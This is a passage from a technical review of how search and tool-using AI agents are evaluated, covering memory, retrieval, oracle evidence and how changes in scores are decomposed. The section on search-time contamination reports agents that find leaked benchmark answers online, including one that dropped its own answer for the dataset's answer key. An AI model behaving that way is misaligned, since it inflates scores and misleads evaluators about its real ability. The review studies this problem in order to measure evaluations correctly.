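The models could answer a quarter of the questions with no tools, but they lost most of those answers when they searched a library that didn't contain the evidence. A net gain from tools can therefore combine a large benefit from finding evidence with a large loss from searching. Suppose a model scores 25% with no tools, 5% with the evidence blocked and 65% with the full index. Then

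$$65 - 25 = (65 - 5) + (5 - 25) = 60 - 20.$$

Tool access raises the score by 40 points overall. Searching an index that lacks the evidence lowers the score by 20 points relative to no tools, and adding the evidence to that index raises it by 60.

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the fall to what it calls intrinsic knowledge dependence. On this account, agents guess an answer from memory, search for confirmation and go wrong when they don't find any. The scores show that agents fail to keep remembered answers, but other explanations for this are plausible.

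One possible explanation for the fall is that the hard negatives misled the agents. With the supporting documents gone, the search engine would rank these lookalikes near the top and present the agent with wrong candidates. If so, agents might do much better when searches returned nothing or only irrelevant documents. The experiment didn't include either condition, so it can't separate the effect of missing confirmation from the effect of misleading documents.

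The prompts could also have contributed. The no-tool prompt encouraged guessing, while the default search prompt included instructions to check claims against credible sources and avoid "unsupported speculation". The harness also prompted agents that reached their limits to answer from the information they had gathered. A model that followed these instructions might withhold a remembered answer that it couldn't confirm. The default prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the Kimi models used a different system prompt and had the two lowest evidence-blocked scores. However, Kimi's prompt might have a similar effect.

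Using the same rule on guessing in both settings would test this. Evaluators could also count how often the remembered answer appears in the agent's reasoning before the agent drops it. If it rarely appears, searching may have stopped the agent from trying to recall it.

Abandoning an unsupported answer can be reasonable, since in ordinary use, failing to find any support for a claim is a reason to doubt it. The evidence-blocked setting penalises this caution because it counts only remembered answers that are correct. To judge whether agents are too quick to change their minds, an evaluator would also need to know how many wrong remembered answers they dropped.

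### Questions about recent events

The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. They drew on records of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events. One question describes a film made by two production companies, one named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026. Reviewers discarded a question if they could answer it from older pages, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

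Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2%. With tools, their average scores over four attempts ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. On these questions, the gain from tools is almost the same as the tool-enabled score, so memory of the answers can hardly affect it. The gain still reflects how well the model searches, how well it uses evidence, and how good the search engine is.

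Every model scored lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. DeepSeek V3.2 fell least, from 51.4% to 37.6%, and Seed 2.0 fell most, from 77.3% to 41.5%. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to the loss of useful memories. To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave people questions from both sets and allowed them only web search. The participants solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of those from BrowseComp, and took similar amounts of time.

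This rules out a large difference in difficulty for people but not for search agents. Recent, obscure facts appear on fewer pages, and the agents' search service may index those pages less well than the search engines people used do. Agents may also find it harder to tell a new film or vulnerability from older ones with similar descriptions.

If most of the drop occurred because models could no longer answer from memory, models with higher no-tool scores on the older questions should have fallen further. The evidence for this is weak. MiniMax M2.5's no-tool score was 24.8 points higher than Kimi K2.5's in the BrowseComp-Plus runs, but its tool-enabled score fell only 2.3 points further on the new questions. Model rankings also stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new questions. The correlation between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH was 0.87, which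 is a small difference with only 11 models. Memory probably accounts for some of the drop, but these results don't show how much.

The number of search turns suggests that agents relied partly on memory. On BrowseComp, they finished many questions within a few turns, as they would if they were checking an answer they already suspected, but they did this much less often on the new questions. Runs could also be short because the question was easy or because the agent found a page containing the benchmark's answer.

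### Finding the benchmark's answers online

Many benchmarks are public, so a search agent can find a question together with its answer. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE. For 3.4% of questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. One agent worked out a wrong answer, compared it with the dataset's answer and adopted that instead.

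All three agents scored higher on the HLE questions for which they had retrieved a copy, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues reran the questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15% on the affected questions, which is good evidence that the copies had helped. The effect on the overall benchmark score was small, about half a point even if the drop was 15 percentage points, because only 3.4% of the questions were affected.

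Blocking one site doesn't remove answers published elsewhere, so Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. With this limit, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those without search. This suggests that agents found a lot of legitimate evidence, and that newer pages also helped. Some of those newer pages may have contained leaked answers, and others new information about the subject. The date filter was imperfect because it relied on the dates recorded for each page.

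Agents differ in how often they find leaked answers. Han and colleagues report that search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. But a later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from the medical benchmark MedQA.

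Those 60 pages could have made little difference to the score, because Gemini answered 97% of the questions correctly without search and 99% with it. In most cases, a leaked answer could only have confirmed one the model already knew. The share of questions with leaked answers is therefore a poor estimate of how much leaks raise a score.

Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leakage. In the mildest, search results only point to the benchmark or to sites that host exam questions. In the second, the agent reads text that matches the question but doesn't give the answer. In the most serious, it reads both the question and the answer. They looked for each kind in Tongyi DeepResearch's trajectories on six sets of medical questions. Their detector found 83.3% of the leaked answers that people had identified on one of these sets, so the true number is probably somewhat higher than they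 report.

Leaked answers were most common on MedMCQA, a benchmark based on Indian medical entrance exams, where the agent found them for 24% of questions. The agent scored 72.5% with search off and 87.3% with search on, a gain of 14.8 points. With search on, it scored about 95% on the questions with leaked answers and about 85% on the rest.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the gain came from leaks. If the agent would have scored 85% on the affected questions without the leaks, the leaks added about 2.5 points. If it would have scored only 72.5%, its overall score with search off, they added about 5.5 points. The effect could be larger if the affected questions were harder than average, but most of the gain probably had other causes.

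The agent's intermediate answers give stronger evidence that it used the leaks. On MedMCQA, its current answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one turn later. This jump overstates the effect somewhat, because Wang and colleagues counted a turn as wrong if the agent had not yet proposed an answer.

The claim that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% is less secure. It is based on Tongyi DeepResearch's scores of 24.8% on 149 HLE questions and 20.8% on the subset with no sign of leakage. Attributing the difference to contamination assumes that the subset is as difficult as the full set. The agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers could have raised its score by at most two points.

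Restricting an agent to trusted sources doesn't necessarily prevent answer leakage. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers on the MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, the leakage rate was 78%.

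## Oracle against tool-enabled: what having to search costs

A model usually scores higher when it receives the gold evidence than when it has to search for it. The difference is how much having to search lowers the score, and it reflects much more than the quality of the search engine. One question from MPW-Bench, Chen, Shen and colleagues' set of questions about invented future events, shows how many steps the oracle setting removes. The model has to determine which ratio will be higher in the 2027-28 Premier League season, Bruno Guimarães's fouls suffered per key pass or Rúben Dias's interceptions per foul committed.

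In the oracle setting, the model is given the four numbers and only has to divide 90 by 75 and 27 by 15, and see that 1.8 is more than 1.2. With a search tool, it has to work out that it needs those four numbers and write a query for each. The search engine has to rank a useful result near the top, and the tool has to show the part of the result that contains the number. The model then has to pick the right figure from text that contains others, such as a key pass rate of 14.7%, and recognise when it has all four and can stop. A failure at any of these steps can lower the tool-enabled score without affecting the oracle score.

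### Three settings in an invented world

Mind-ParaWorld, the framework behind MPW-Bench, replaces the web with a language model that writes search results. The model first checks whether a query is for a single piece of information, such as one player's interceptions in one season. If it is, the model writes four short news items. At least one states the value if it is among the question's atomic facts; otherwise, all four contain only background. A query that combines several pieces of information, such as a comparison, returns vague commentary even if all the underlying facts are among the atomic facts. Such a query is more likely to succeed on a real search engine, because a page comparing two players may well exist.

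Chen, Shen and colleagues test models in three settings. Setting A is the oracle setting. In Setting B, guided search, the model has the search tool and advice on using it. One version of the advice, the guidance prompt, explains that each query should ask for one attribute of one entity and gives examples. A longer version adds worked plans for several questions. In Setting C, unguided search, the prompt contains only the question and a basic description of the tool. In every setting, a run ends when the model answers or after 32 turns.

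Besides accuracy, the search settings record coverage, counted in facts, and the hit rate, which is the share of searches that returned a fact.

Suppose a question has eight facts and an agent makes ten searches. If four searches each return one of the facts, but two of those return the same fact, coverage is 3/8 and the hit rate is 4/10.

The table shows the results with the guidance prompt for the seven models that ran in all three settings.

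| Model | A: oracle | B: guided | C: unguided | Coverage in B | Coverage in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.01% | 44.15% | 38.56% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| MiniMax-m2.1 | 82.46% | 39.99% | 31.84% | 36.0% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-m2 | 67.23% | 34.33% | 25.44% | 29.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.04% | 27.24% | 18.35% | 24.0% | 12.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.40% | 19.09% | 7.40% | 23.2% | 5.1% |
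| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.14% | 15.80% | 15.36% | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| Youtu Agent 7B | 67.91% | 4.23% | 5.53% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Qwen3-32B has the best oracle score of the seven models but ranks fourth in both search settings, so a model's skill at combining facts is a poor guide to how well it will do when it has to find them.

### What advice on searching changes

The total effect of the advice, B minus C, is 8.9 points for Qwen3-32B and 5.6 for MindWatcher, about an eighth of each model's gap between oracle and unguided search. Only the system prompt changes between the two settings, so the comparison isolates the advice fairly well. But the effect depends on the prompt's wording. With the longer prompt, the gain falls to 5.5 points for Qwen3-32B and rises to 9.0 for MindWatcher.

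The advice also raised coverage, from 12.3% to 24.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 5.1% to 23.2% for Tongyi DeepResearch. This is good evidence that badly written queries had lowered both models' scores. But some of those queries might have worked on a real search engine, so part of the gain may come from following the simulated engine's rule against combined queries.

A minus B is the loss that remains after the model receives the advice, which was 63.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 40.9 for MindWatcher. Guided search, which Chen, Shen and colleagues describe as a way to factor out query quality, does so only partly. With the guidance prompt, the hit rate was 42.6% for Qwen3-32B and 47.8% for MindWatcher, so most of their searches still found no fact. A minus B therefore includes the effect of some badly written queries, along with failing to break up the question, stopping too early, and misreading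 the results.

It also includes some reasonable queries that the engine couldn't answer. One question asks how well the basketball player De'Aaron Fox shot close to the basket against the New York Knicks, with their centre Mitchell Robinson on the court and off it. An agent searched for Fox's overall shooting percentage in that area, which is a single piece of information and a sensible place to start. The engine gave no figure, as it would for any statistic missing from the fact list. A real sports site would probably have it.

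### The missing no-tool score

Without a no-tool setting, Chen, Shen and colleagues couldn't measure how often models guess correctly. Youtu Agent scored 5.53% in unguided search, although it made only 0.74 searches per question and found 0.7% of the facts. Almost all of its correct answers must have come without complete evidence, which suggests that this model would get around 5% of questions right by guessing.

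The floor is probably higher for models that guess more readily or reason better from partial evidence. MindWatcher's coverage gives a rough idea. It can have found every fact on at most 34.9% of the questions, its average coverage in unguided search. If it answered those questions as accurately as in the oracle setting, they contributed at most

$$0.349 \times 85.01 = 29.7$$

points. The other 8.9 points of its 38.56 must come from the remaining 65.1% of questions, on which it was right at least 14% of the time. This isn't a pure guessing rate, since the agent had often found some of the facts. But it means that the gap understates how often MindWatcher failed to gather all the evidence.

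A no-tool run would measure the floor directly and take little compute, since each question needs only one short prompt. Evaluators could then report search scores on the questions a model doesn't get right by guessing.

### Stopping too early

Chen, Shen and colleagues report that many models answer before they have enough evidence, a failure they call premature stopping. Some models search too few times to have found enough evidence. Each search can return at most one fact, so coverage can't exceed the number of searches divided by the number of facts. The hard questions have at least 11 facts each, and Qwen3-32B averaged 1.90 searches on them in the unguided setting. Even if every search had found a new fact, its average coverage would have been at most 17%, and it was actually 2.2%.

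MindWatcher, by contrast, averaged 12 searches on the hard questions, enough to find every fact on an 11-fact question, but only 30.3% of those searches returned a fact, and its coverage was 18.2%. In its longer runs, searches after about the sixteenth found almost nothing new, so more searches would help this agent only if they were also better. Agents also did not get better at searching as a run went on. In MiniMax-m2.1's longest runs, the cumulative share of searches that had returned a fact fell from 23% after the first search to 13% after the 28th.

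Search results can encourage an agent to stop. In the De'Aaron Fox example, the agent never put Robinson's name in a query. The simulated engine produced articles stating that public sources didn't offer such detailed statistics and that the league planned to release them in 2028. After four searches, the agent said the data weren't public and estimated a difference of 15 to 20 percentage points. The reference answer was 44.4% with Robinson on the court and 64.3% with him off it. Stopping was a mistake, since a better query might have found the numbers, but it was reasonable given what the agent had read.

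An evaluator could measure how much premature stopping lowers accuracy by making agents continue searching and seeing whether they improve. Chen, Ma and colleagues did something close to this on BrowseComp-Plus by changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20B. With the same embedding retriever, the model made 1.9 searches per question at low effort and 23.9 at high effort. Coverage rose from 17.4% to 49.3%, and accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. Extra reasoning may also have improved the model's queries and its reading of the results, so stopping later may not account for all of the 21-point gain.

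### Supporting documents on BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp-Plus measures how much worse models do when they have to search a fixed library of real web pages. To build it, Chen, Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it look for supporting pages. Student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue, adding others where necessary. 830 of the original 1,266 questions remained. On average, each question has 6.1 supporting documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer, and about 76 distracting documents found by searching Google for parts of the question.

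The fixed library lets an evaluator change the retriever while keeping the agent and the documents the same. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Embedding retriever | Coverage, BM25 | Coverage, embedding | Searches, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.86% | 14.58% | 35.42% | 16.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 | 26.18% | 55.90% | 70.12% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 21.7 |
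| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.47% | 19.04% | 28.67% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 6.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.13% | 28.67% | 42.89% | 35.5% | 52.6% | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96% | 3.49% | 10.36% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 0.9 |

GPT-4.1's oracle score was 93.49%. Annotators reviewed its errors and concluded that the documents contained what it needed, so the remaining 6.51% are failures to synthesize the evidence. The no-search scores show that memory and guessing add little for this model. Its recovered fraction is 12% with BM25 and 35% with the embedding retriever.

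Coverage also depends heavily on the agent's queries. When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave BM25 each full question as a single query, its top five results contained 1.2% of the supporting documents. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries for BM25, it retrieved 61.7% of them over about 23 searches.

The size of the gap is specific to this library. Chen, Ma and colleagues expanded it to nearly 9.8 million documents and retested Qwen3-32B. Its score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, which cut the embedding retriever's advantage from 6.9 points to 1.7. They note that a larger collection gives BM25 better estimates of how rare each word is. GPT-5 scored 59.9% when it searched the web through Google, between its scores with the two retrievers on the fixed library. The accuracy a model loses by having to search the fixed library therefore differs from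 what it would lose by searching the web.

### What the search tool shows

The search tool also showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, whereas the oracle prompt apparently contained whole documents, so part of the gap between the two settings comes from this truncation rather than from having to search.

With the embedding retriever, Chen, Ma and colleagues narrowed GPT-4.1's 58-point gap by 8 points when they added a tool for opening whole documents. The interface could account for more of the gap, because GPT-4.1 opened only 1.85 documents per question and may not have opened others it needed to read in full.

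Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, changed more of the search tool. Their agent, Pi-Serini, uses BM25 to rank up to 1,000 documents per query, but the model initially sees extracts from only five. The model can browse further down the list or open a document and read it in sections. They also changed two BM25 settings, which control how much repeated words count and how much the method penalises long documents. The defaults suit shorter texts than these web pages.

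With these changes, GPT-5 scored 74.6% using BM25, compared with 58.3% in the original BM25 runs under the same judge. That is slightly above the 73.0% from the original runs with the embedding retriever. Much of BM25's apparent weakness in 2025 therefore came from its settings and the tool around it.

In Pi-Serini, the search tool showed GPT-5 extracts from 62.7% of the supporting documents, compared with 61.7% in the original runs. But GPT-5 ran only 11 searches per question instead of 23, and it opened about four documents. Being able to read past the start of a document may explain much of the 16-point gain, although the prompt and the limits on each run also changed.

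In a separate test with GPT-5.4, Hsu and colleagues changed only the BM25 settings. Accuracy on 100 questions rose from 64% to 82%. They had chosen the settings using questions from the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on other benchmarks.

### What counts as found

Coverage helps to explain an accuracy score only if the evaluator states what counts as finding a document. Hsu and colleagues record separately whether the search tool returned it, whether the model was shown an extract, and whether the model opened or cited it. Claude Haiku 4.5's searches returned 94.1% of the supporting documents, but many of these were far down result lists, in parts the model never browsed. It was shown extracts from 58.2% of the supporting documents and opened or cited 40.9%. Its accuracy of 54.8% therefore doesn't show that it had nearly all the evidence and failed to use it.

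Longer lists of search results can raise coverage without showing the model much more. When Hsu and colleagues increased the number of documents per search from 5 to 1,000, GPT-5.4's coverage by returned documents rose from 70.5% to 95.8%. Coverage by extracts seen also started at 70.5% but never exceeded 74.7%. The documents a model saw are a better measure than the documents returned for diagnosing why it answered wrongly.

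Average coverage can also mislead, because 50% could mean that an agent found all the evidence for half the questions or half the evidence for every question. A model that always answers correctly when it has all the evidence would score at least 50% in the first case but might score close to zero in the second. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of questions with complete coverage and the accuracy on those questions.

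Chen, Shen and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage on MPW-Bench and found that the two rise together for nearly all the models. Difficulty could produce much of this pattern, since questions with fewer facts are easier both to cover and to answer. The guidance result is stronger evidence because the questions stay the same. On hard questions, the guidance prompt raised Qwen3-32B's coverage from 2.2% to 8.7% and its accuracy from 9.7% to 14.0%.

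Sometimes accuracy and coverage move in opposite directions. On the public BrowseComp-Plus results table, hosted by the retrieval research project Tevatron, GPT-5 with Mixedbread's search service reached 74.1% accuracy with 80.3% coverage in October 2025. In December, a different team's entry with the same model and service reached 78.4% accuracy with 48.9% coverage and made twice as many searches. The lower coverage doesn't show that the later agent had worse evidence, because it may have found support in documents that annotators hadn't marked, or its harness may have recorded only some of what it read.

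### Scores since 2025

Search scores on BrowseComp-Plus have risen considerably since the first results. In the 2025 runs, GPT-5 scored 70.1% with the embedding retriever. LightOn (2026), a company that makes retrievers, announced 87.6% in March 2026 with its small model Reason-ModernColBERT. The agent was GPT-5, according to *Agent-ModernColBERT*, LightOn's page for a later retriever. Hsu and colleagues reached 83.1% with GPT-5.5 and BM25 in May 2026.

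The 58- and 79-point gaps for GPT-4.1 are therefore out of date as a measure of how much having to search lowers a model's score. The best search scores are now within about six points of GPT-4.1's oracle score, but this difference may understate the current gap, because a newer model might score higher than GPT-4.1 when given the documents.

Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight 30-billion-parameter model, shows how much the search system can matter. In Tevatron's table, it scored 34.0% with BM25 and 44.5% with the embedding retriever. *AgentIR* (2026) raised this to 66.3% with a retriever designed to use the agent's reasoning. *CORE* (2026) reached 80.1% in November with a system that also manages the agent's context. The last two results come from different harnesses, and *CORE* used a different judge, so retrieval alone may not explain the whole rise.

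Scores from different reports are also hard to compare because the agents may have different tools. On BrowseComp-Plus, *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives its agents up to 100 turns and a tool for reading full documents. In GPT-4.1's original runs, the model had only the 512-token extracts.

### When retrieval is the bottleneck

MPW-Bench uses a simulated search engine designed to return the value whenever an agent queries a listed fact, so the engine's ranking can't be the bottleneck. Low coverage there suggests problems with how agents break up questions, write queries and decide when to stop.

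On BrowseComp-Plus, replacing BM25 with the embedding retriever raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 21 points and its coverage by 20 points. The agent, questions and documents stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that BM25, as configured, was limiting the model's accuracy. The case would be stronger if GPT-4.1 were also about as accurate as in the oracle setting on the questions where its searches returned all the evidence.

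Changing the agent while keeping the retriever fixed also makes a large difference. GPT-5 scores 35 points higher than GPT-4.1 with the embedding retriever, but it also scores 22 points higher without searching, so memory may account for much of its lead. Memory is less of a concern with gpt-oss-120B at high effort, which scores slightly lower than GPT-4.1 without searching. It still beats GPT-4.1 by 14 points with BM25 and by 7 with the embedding retriever, while making about twice as many searches. Searching more seems to make up for some of a weak retriever's failures.

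The same model and retriever can give very different results in different runs. Tevatron's table includes a second set of runs for gpt-oss-120B at high effort, from December 2025. In these, the model made more than twice as many searches with both retrievers, and its score rose from 44.1% to 57.0% with the embedding retriever and from 29.2% to 43.6% with BM25. The score increases are about as large as the gain from changing the retriever, so an evaluator who had only the first runs would have blamed the retriever for lost points that the agent could have gained by searching more.

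Agents can also differ in how they handle a wrong candidate answer. Hsu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 83.1% and 69.8% with the same search tools. When a candidate didn't fit the clues, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and return to the question. Claude often kept searching for more about the same candidate, a failure they call premature branch commitment. Claude averaged 6.8 searches per question, and GPT-5.5 averaged 13.5. A retriever that ranked the right candidate first could help, but so could an agent that dropped wrong candidates sooner.

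How much a better search system helps depends on the agent. In *CORE*, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 80.1% and OpenResearcher, another 30-billion-parameter agent, scored 62.4% with the same retrieval and context management. With the ordinary embedding retriever in Tevatron's table, Tongyi's better result was 51.9% and OpenResearcher scored 60.9%. Tongyi therefore scored 28 points higher with the new system, while OpenResearcher scored less than two points higher. Differences between the harnesses and judges may explain some of this, but a test on Tongyi alone would have greatly overstated the system's benefit to OpenResearcher.

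## Intermediate settings that change one component at a time

On BrowseComp-Plus, changing only the retriever or only the agent identified the source of some of the lost points. Evaluators can do the same for other parts of a tool-enabled run by adding settings between the two they want to compare. Each added setting introduces one component, such as the tool-calling prompt, the calls themselves or the tools' results.

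### From plain reasoning to working tools

Zhang and colleagues tested four successive conditions on HotpotQA and GSM8K. Every prompt contained the facts needed for the answer, usually among distracting sentences. In the first condition, the model used plain step-by-step reasoning without tools. In the second, the prompt followed the style of tool calling, but the model still had no tools. In the third, the model could call dummy tools that returned a placeholder instead of a result. In the fourth, the tools worked. For HotpotQA, they could search and read the sentences in the prompt, compare values and calculate.

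These are the scores of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

| Condition | HotpotQA | Change | GSM8K | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 74.79% | | 85.44% | |
| Tool-style prompt, no tools | 70.92% | −3.87 | 84.84% | −0.60 |
| Dummy tools | 56.69% | −14.23 | 30.64% | −54.20 |
| Working tools | 72.32% | +15.63 | 52.08% | +21.44 |
| Whole chain | | −2.47 | | −33.36 |

With $A$ for accuracy, the decomposition is

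$$A_{\text{working}} - A_{\text{plain}} = (A_{\text{style}} - A_{\text{plain}}) + (A_{\text{dummy}} - A_{\text{style}}) + (A_{\text{working}} - A_{\text{dummy}}).$$

For HotpotQA, this gives

$$72.32 - 74.79 = -3.87 - 14.23 + 15.63 = -2.47.$$

The three changes add up to the total whatever the conditions contain, because the intermediate scores cancel. This is therefore not evidence that each step measures what its name suggests.

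Taken at face value, the first two changes together measure the loss caused by the tool format. On HotpotQA that loss would be 18.1 points, and working tools would recover 15.6 of them. An evaluator who compared only the first and last settings would see a loss of 2.5 points and might conclude that tools hardly affected the model.

On GSM8K, the working calculator recovered less than half of the points lost with the dummy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast with HotpotQA to the type of task. A maths problem needs a sequence of calculations, and one wrong step ruins the answer, whereas a HotpotQA model can often still read the answer in the text. The two larger models showed the same contrast with smaller losses. Over the whole chain, Qwen3-32B lost 15.6 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on HotpotQA, and GPT-4.1-mini lost 14.1 and 0.6.

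The HotpotQA scores aren't fully comparable between models. Qwen3-4B's answer had to match the reference exactly, but the other two models' answers only had to contain it. A new prompt that changed only the wording of an answer could therefore lower Qwen3-4B's score without affecting the other two.

### What the dummy tools measure

The dummy condition is meant to separate the overhead of calling tools from any benefit they provide. But an empty result can also mislead a model that searches for a sentence, because it may conclude that the evidence doesn't exist even though it is in the prompt. The model probably couldn't avoid this by ignoring the tools, since Zhang and colleagues describe tool runs that start with a required call, and agents with dummy tools averaged at least one call per question.

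Any points lost this way appear twice in the decomposition, first as a loss from calling tools and then as a gain from making them work. If a less misleading placeholder had raised the dummy score on HotpotQA by 10 points, to 66.69%, the last two changes would have been −4.23 and +5.63 instead of −14.23 and +15.63, and the net loss would have been the same.

Results for individual questions suggest that the calling format did not cause most of the loss seen with dummy tools. Zhang and colleagues traced each of the working-tool agent's errors back to the earliest condition in which the model had got that question wrong. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B made 494 errors with working tools on 1,785 prompts (357 questions in five versions each). Only 7.1% of those errors, about 35, first appeared with the dummy tools. That is 2% of the prompts, although the dummy tools had lowered the score by 14 points.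 Most of the loss therefore disappeared once the tools returned real results. A loss caused by the calling format would have remained, because the working tools use the same format.

The sentences that Qwen3-4B cited as evidence show the same pattern. Their F1 against the gold sentences was 48.3 with the tool-style prompt, 17.4 with dummy tools and 45.5 with working tools. After an empty search, the model apparently stopped relying on sentences it could still see.

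Comparing the first and last settings in the chain gives another estimate of the loss caused by the tool format on HotpotQA. The supporting sentences were already in the prompt, so a tool for searching them could add little. If working tools added nothing, the format caused the whole net loss of 2.5 points; if they added 3 points, it caused a loss of 5.5, which is still far below 18.1.

On GSM8K, more of the loss persisted. About 700 of Qwen3-4B's 1,198 errors first appeared with the dummy calculator and remained when the calculator worked. That is 28% of the 2,500 prompts, too many for the placeholder to explain. The prompt's wording is a likelier cause. It included instructions to use the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head", so a model with a dummy calculator had no permitted way to reach the answer. The response template also put the final answer before the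 reasoning, the reverse of the order required by the plain-reasoning prompt. Both changes discourage step-by-step reasoning, and neither is necessary for calling a tool.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the loss by training a small classifier to decide, whenever the agent was about to answer, whether to make it continue. On held-out GSM8K questions, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%. Adding an instruction to reason in words before the next calculation raised it to 74.9%, which closed three quarters of the gap to plain reasoning. The agent still called its calculator in the same format, so the format alone can't account for most of the original loss.

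The loss was also much smaller in another harness, TIDE-Bench, at 2.8 points. Its prompts and tools were different, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause, but it shows that the 33-point loss depends on more than the model and dataset.

A better dummy tool would return a message that it is out of service, and the prompt would let the model work without it. If the score then stayed close to the score for the tool-style prompt, the original loss came from misleading results and restrictive instructions.

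Disabling a tool is more informative when the model has no other way to get the result. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3 models used code for one step of a long symbolic calculation. For the next step, the record of that work stayed in their context, but they couldn't run any more code. Their accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than a random choice among 220 options, and extra attempts didn't help. The models needed to execute code for that step, and having the earlier tool call in context wasn't enough.

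### The order of the steps

A chain adds its components in one order, and the gain credited to each component can depend on that order. The invented model from earlier scores 40 with no tools, 65 with tools, 90 with gold evidence and 88 with both, so tools raise the score by 25 points if they are added first and lower it by 2 if they are added after gold evidence.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, averages a component's contribution over every possible order:

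$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ components, $S$ is the set already switched on, and $v(S)$ is the score with that set. In the example, tools get 11.5 points, the average of 25 and −2, and evidence gets 36.5, the average of 23 and 50. These add up to the 48-point difference between 40 and 88.

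*More Is Not Always Better* computed these values from its 32 combinations of five agent components, using a model with 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, tool use added 17.7 points on average, while planning subtracted 2.9. These averages can hide large differences between contexts. On 100 GSM8K questions, adding structured reasoning raised the score of an agent with tools and reflection from 33% to 43%, but when the agent also had memory, the score rose only from 38% to 42%. With so few questions, this difference could be due to chance. The values also depend on the model. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) found that replacing the default model changed the absolute values, although the rankings of the tested models stayed about 85% consistent.

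Some orders are hard to run in a tool-calling chain because a tool normally can't return a result before the model makes a call. Guo and colleagues partly get around this by editing finished trajectories, including one version that keeps the result and deletes the call.

### Newer models

The models in the chain are small or dated. The closest tests on newer models cover either the first step of the chain or only its two ends.

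*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Ten models answered maths, science and logic questions without extended reasoning. Requesting a format lowered average accuracy for each of the six open-weight models, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Among the four closed models, GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points, but the three newer ones gained: Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.2 points, and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast by 2.5 each.

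Lee and colleagues split the performance loss for the open-weight models into the part caused by the prompt, which asks for the format, and the part caused by constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed the effect with the prompt alone. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass recovered most of the loss, which fits the explanation that the GSM8K prompt hurt performance by crowding out reasoning.

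Constrained decoding lowered the average score of GPT-5.4 nano, one of the newer models, by 15.9 points. The drop came from XML, Markdown and LaTeX, while JSON scores barely fell. Tool calls usually use JSON, so the drop in the average overstates the harm to agents.

Other work also casts doubt on the idea that requiring a particular output format generally reduces performance. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal study that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But all of this evidence concerns the format of answers, and tests of JSON answers don't cover an agent's decisions about when to call a tool, what to ask for and how to treat the result.

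Comparisons of the no-tool and tool-enabled ends of the chain give mixed results. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), tools lowered maths accuracy by 4.1 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct but raised it by 4.0 for gpt-oss-20B and 10.5 for Qwen3-Coder-30B. In TIDE-Bench, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each changed by less than a point on GSM8K, so the large losses in the chain don't seem to carry over to stronger models, although GPT-5.4 lost 9.2 points on HotpotQA. A run with the tool-style prompt and no tools would show whether the format caused any of that loss.

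### Gold evidence with the tools left on

Because every prompt in the chain contains the evidence, the 15.63 points that working tools added on HotpotQA don't measure the benefit of search. The prompts can be used to measure how much tools lower the score of a model that already has the evidence, which is the fourth cell of the grid.

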